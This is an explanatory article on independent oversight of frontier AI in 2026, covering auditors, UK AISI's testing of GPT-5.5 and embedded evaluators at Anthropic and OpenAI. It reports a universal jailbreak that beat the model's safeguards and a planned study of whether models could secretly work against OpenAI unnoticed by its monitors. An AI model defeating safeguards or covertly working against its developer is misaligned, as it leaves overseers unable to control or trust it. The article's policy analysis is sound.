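Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and has an internal team check that its controls work. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

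An auditor's report to the board would be harder to ignore than a complaint to the team that built the model. But the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor. An auditor could also find that every control works as intended without judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The companies plan to meet regularly to develop standards, but the government hasn't said how it will check that they follow the accord.

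### What British testers could say about GPT-5.5

UK AISI measures models' dangerous abilities before release, and its own experts attack the models' safeguards. Developers give it access voluntarily, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* confirms. If the institute finds a problem, developers don't have to fix it or delay the release.

The institute's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows the usefulness and limits of such an evaluation. The table draws on Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

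| A decision-maker's question | What the evaluation could say |
|---|---|
| Can the model carry out a long attack? | Yes, in a simulation. It completed a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. |
| Could experts defeat the safeguards on the version tested? | Yes. They needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for many different requests. |
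| Do the safeguards on the released version work? | UK AISI could not verify this. |
| How likely is a serious attack? | The tests did not measure this. It also depends on the attackers, their targets and OpenAI's monitoring. |

OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside red teams had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified serious jailbreaks for hacking. But blocking the known jailbreaks doesn't show how hard it is to find a new one. UK AISI would have been well placed to check, but could not properly test the final version.

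Even a second test might have needed much more time than the first. Suppose the improved safeguards take an expert 60 hours on average to defeat, with the same chance of success in every hour. An expert would fail to defeat them in a six-hour test about 90% of the time (e^(−6/60) ≈ 0.90). To claim with 95% confidence that the average is at least 60 hours, testers would need about 180 hours without a success (60 × ln 20 ≈ 180), which five experts could complete in about a week.

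The evaluation therefore gave OpenAI good reason to improve its safeguards, but not enough evidence that the improvements had worked. OpenAI could still cite its monitoring and its power to ban accounts. But for a model this good at hacking, waiting a week or two for an independent retest seems worthwhile.

### Letting evaluators inside

An evaluator who works inside a company could follow a model's training, question staff and investigate failures that an ordinary pre-release test would miss. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let in such "embedded evaluators", with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

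Anthropic first chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard, however careful its staff are.

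The companies and evaluators then disagreed about publication. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve whole reports.

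Ten days later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company equipment, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

- Evaluators at the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can remove certain details, but the evaluators can object publicly.
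- METR is at the top tier, with similar publication rights and the most access. It still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's policy doesn't automatically require such a review when a model is close to a weapons threshold, so the review is a useful addition. But SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, and readers would have more reason to trust a favourable review if Anthropic could not block a critical one.

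OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The details in the table come from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
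| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Lasts six weeks, and results on purely internal models stay private |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the work but thinks it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can speak to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They also focus on how models behave and whether safeguards work, so they won't provide a second opinion on a capability rating such as Astra's.

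Evaluators also need developers' employees to be willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told reporters they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which might help, but employees would still need to trust that speaking honestly was safe.

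### Evidence that others can check

The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that advises on science policy, objects to how much trust Executive Order 14409 requires. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the public should not have to accept AI systems on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". On her reading of the order, the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

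Liu wants research centres that work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since early access to a powerful model is valuable and nobody outside the government can tell who qualifies.

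This would be a clear improvement, but only people with security clearance could verify most of the evidence. The centres also depend on the Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, so they might hesitate to contradict it. Publishing a short account of each assessment, with the reasons for any disagreement, would give the public more information to judge.

Cost is one objection to more outside testing. Liu replies that the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Independent non-profits may lack these, and few have a steady income that doesn't come from the companies they assess. Large developers could pay into a common fund that someone else controls, so that no company could reward a favourable evaluator.

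David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, has raised another objection, warning that excessive testing could slow releases and innovation, the Hindustan Times reports. But outsiders can begin testing while a developer is still using a model internally. For Mythos Preview, that period lasted longer than the executive order's 30-day review.

Confidentiality is harder to handle, because the information needed to assess a model's risk may also include trade secrets. An evaluator could take them to a competitor, and the Congressional Research Service warns that a government collection of sensitive model details could attract hackers. Technical methods may reduce the problem. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

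Some protections would make the shortage of experts worse. The companies have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, which could leave some developers with nobody suitable. Even METR's team at Anthropic may be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a whole AI company, and that large banks have permanent teams of examiners. He is right about the scale, but six people can still examine one important claim thoroughly.

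### Can an outside finding stop a release?

In the EU, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model. It must make that decision itself, and an independent evaluator's report is only evidence.

The British institute has no such power, and neither does CAISI under its agreements. The voluntary framework rests on an order that explicitly avoids creating a licensing system. The American government may have other means, however. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, but does not identify the legal power the administration used or the tests behind the decision. The case suggests that the government can compel a company to act on a dangerous model even when testing is voluntary.

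More federal rules may follow. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, so its advice is due in early 2027. The state audits that begin in Illinois in 2028 will check compliance, but the auditor won't be able to block releases.

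For now, most outside findings have an effect only if they persuade people. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a staff survey on the use of the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic was free to reject the criticism, but readers now had a specific reason to doubt its argument.

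A developer could give such findings more force by promising in its published safety framework not to release a model until a named evaluator has confirmed certain claims. In California, breaking that promise could lead to a penalty under SB 53.
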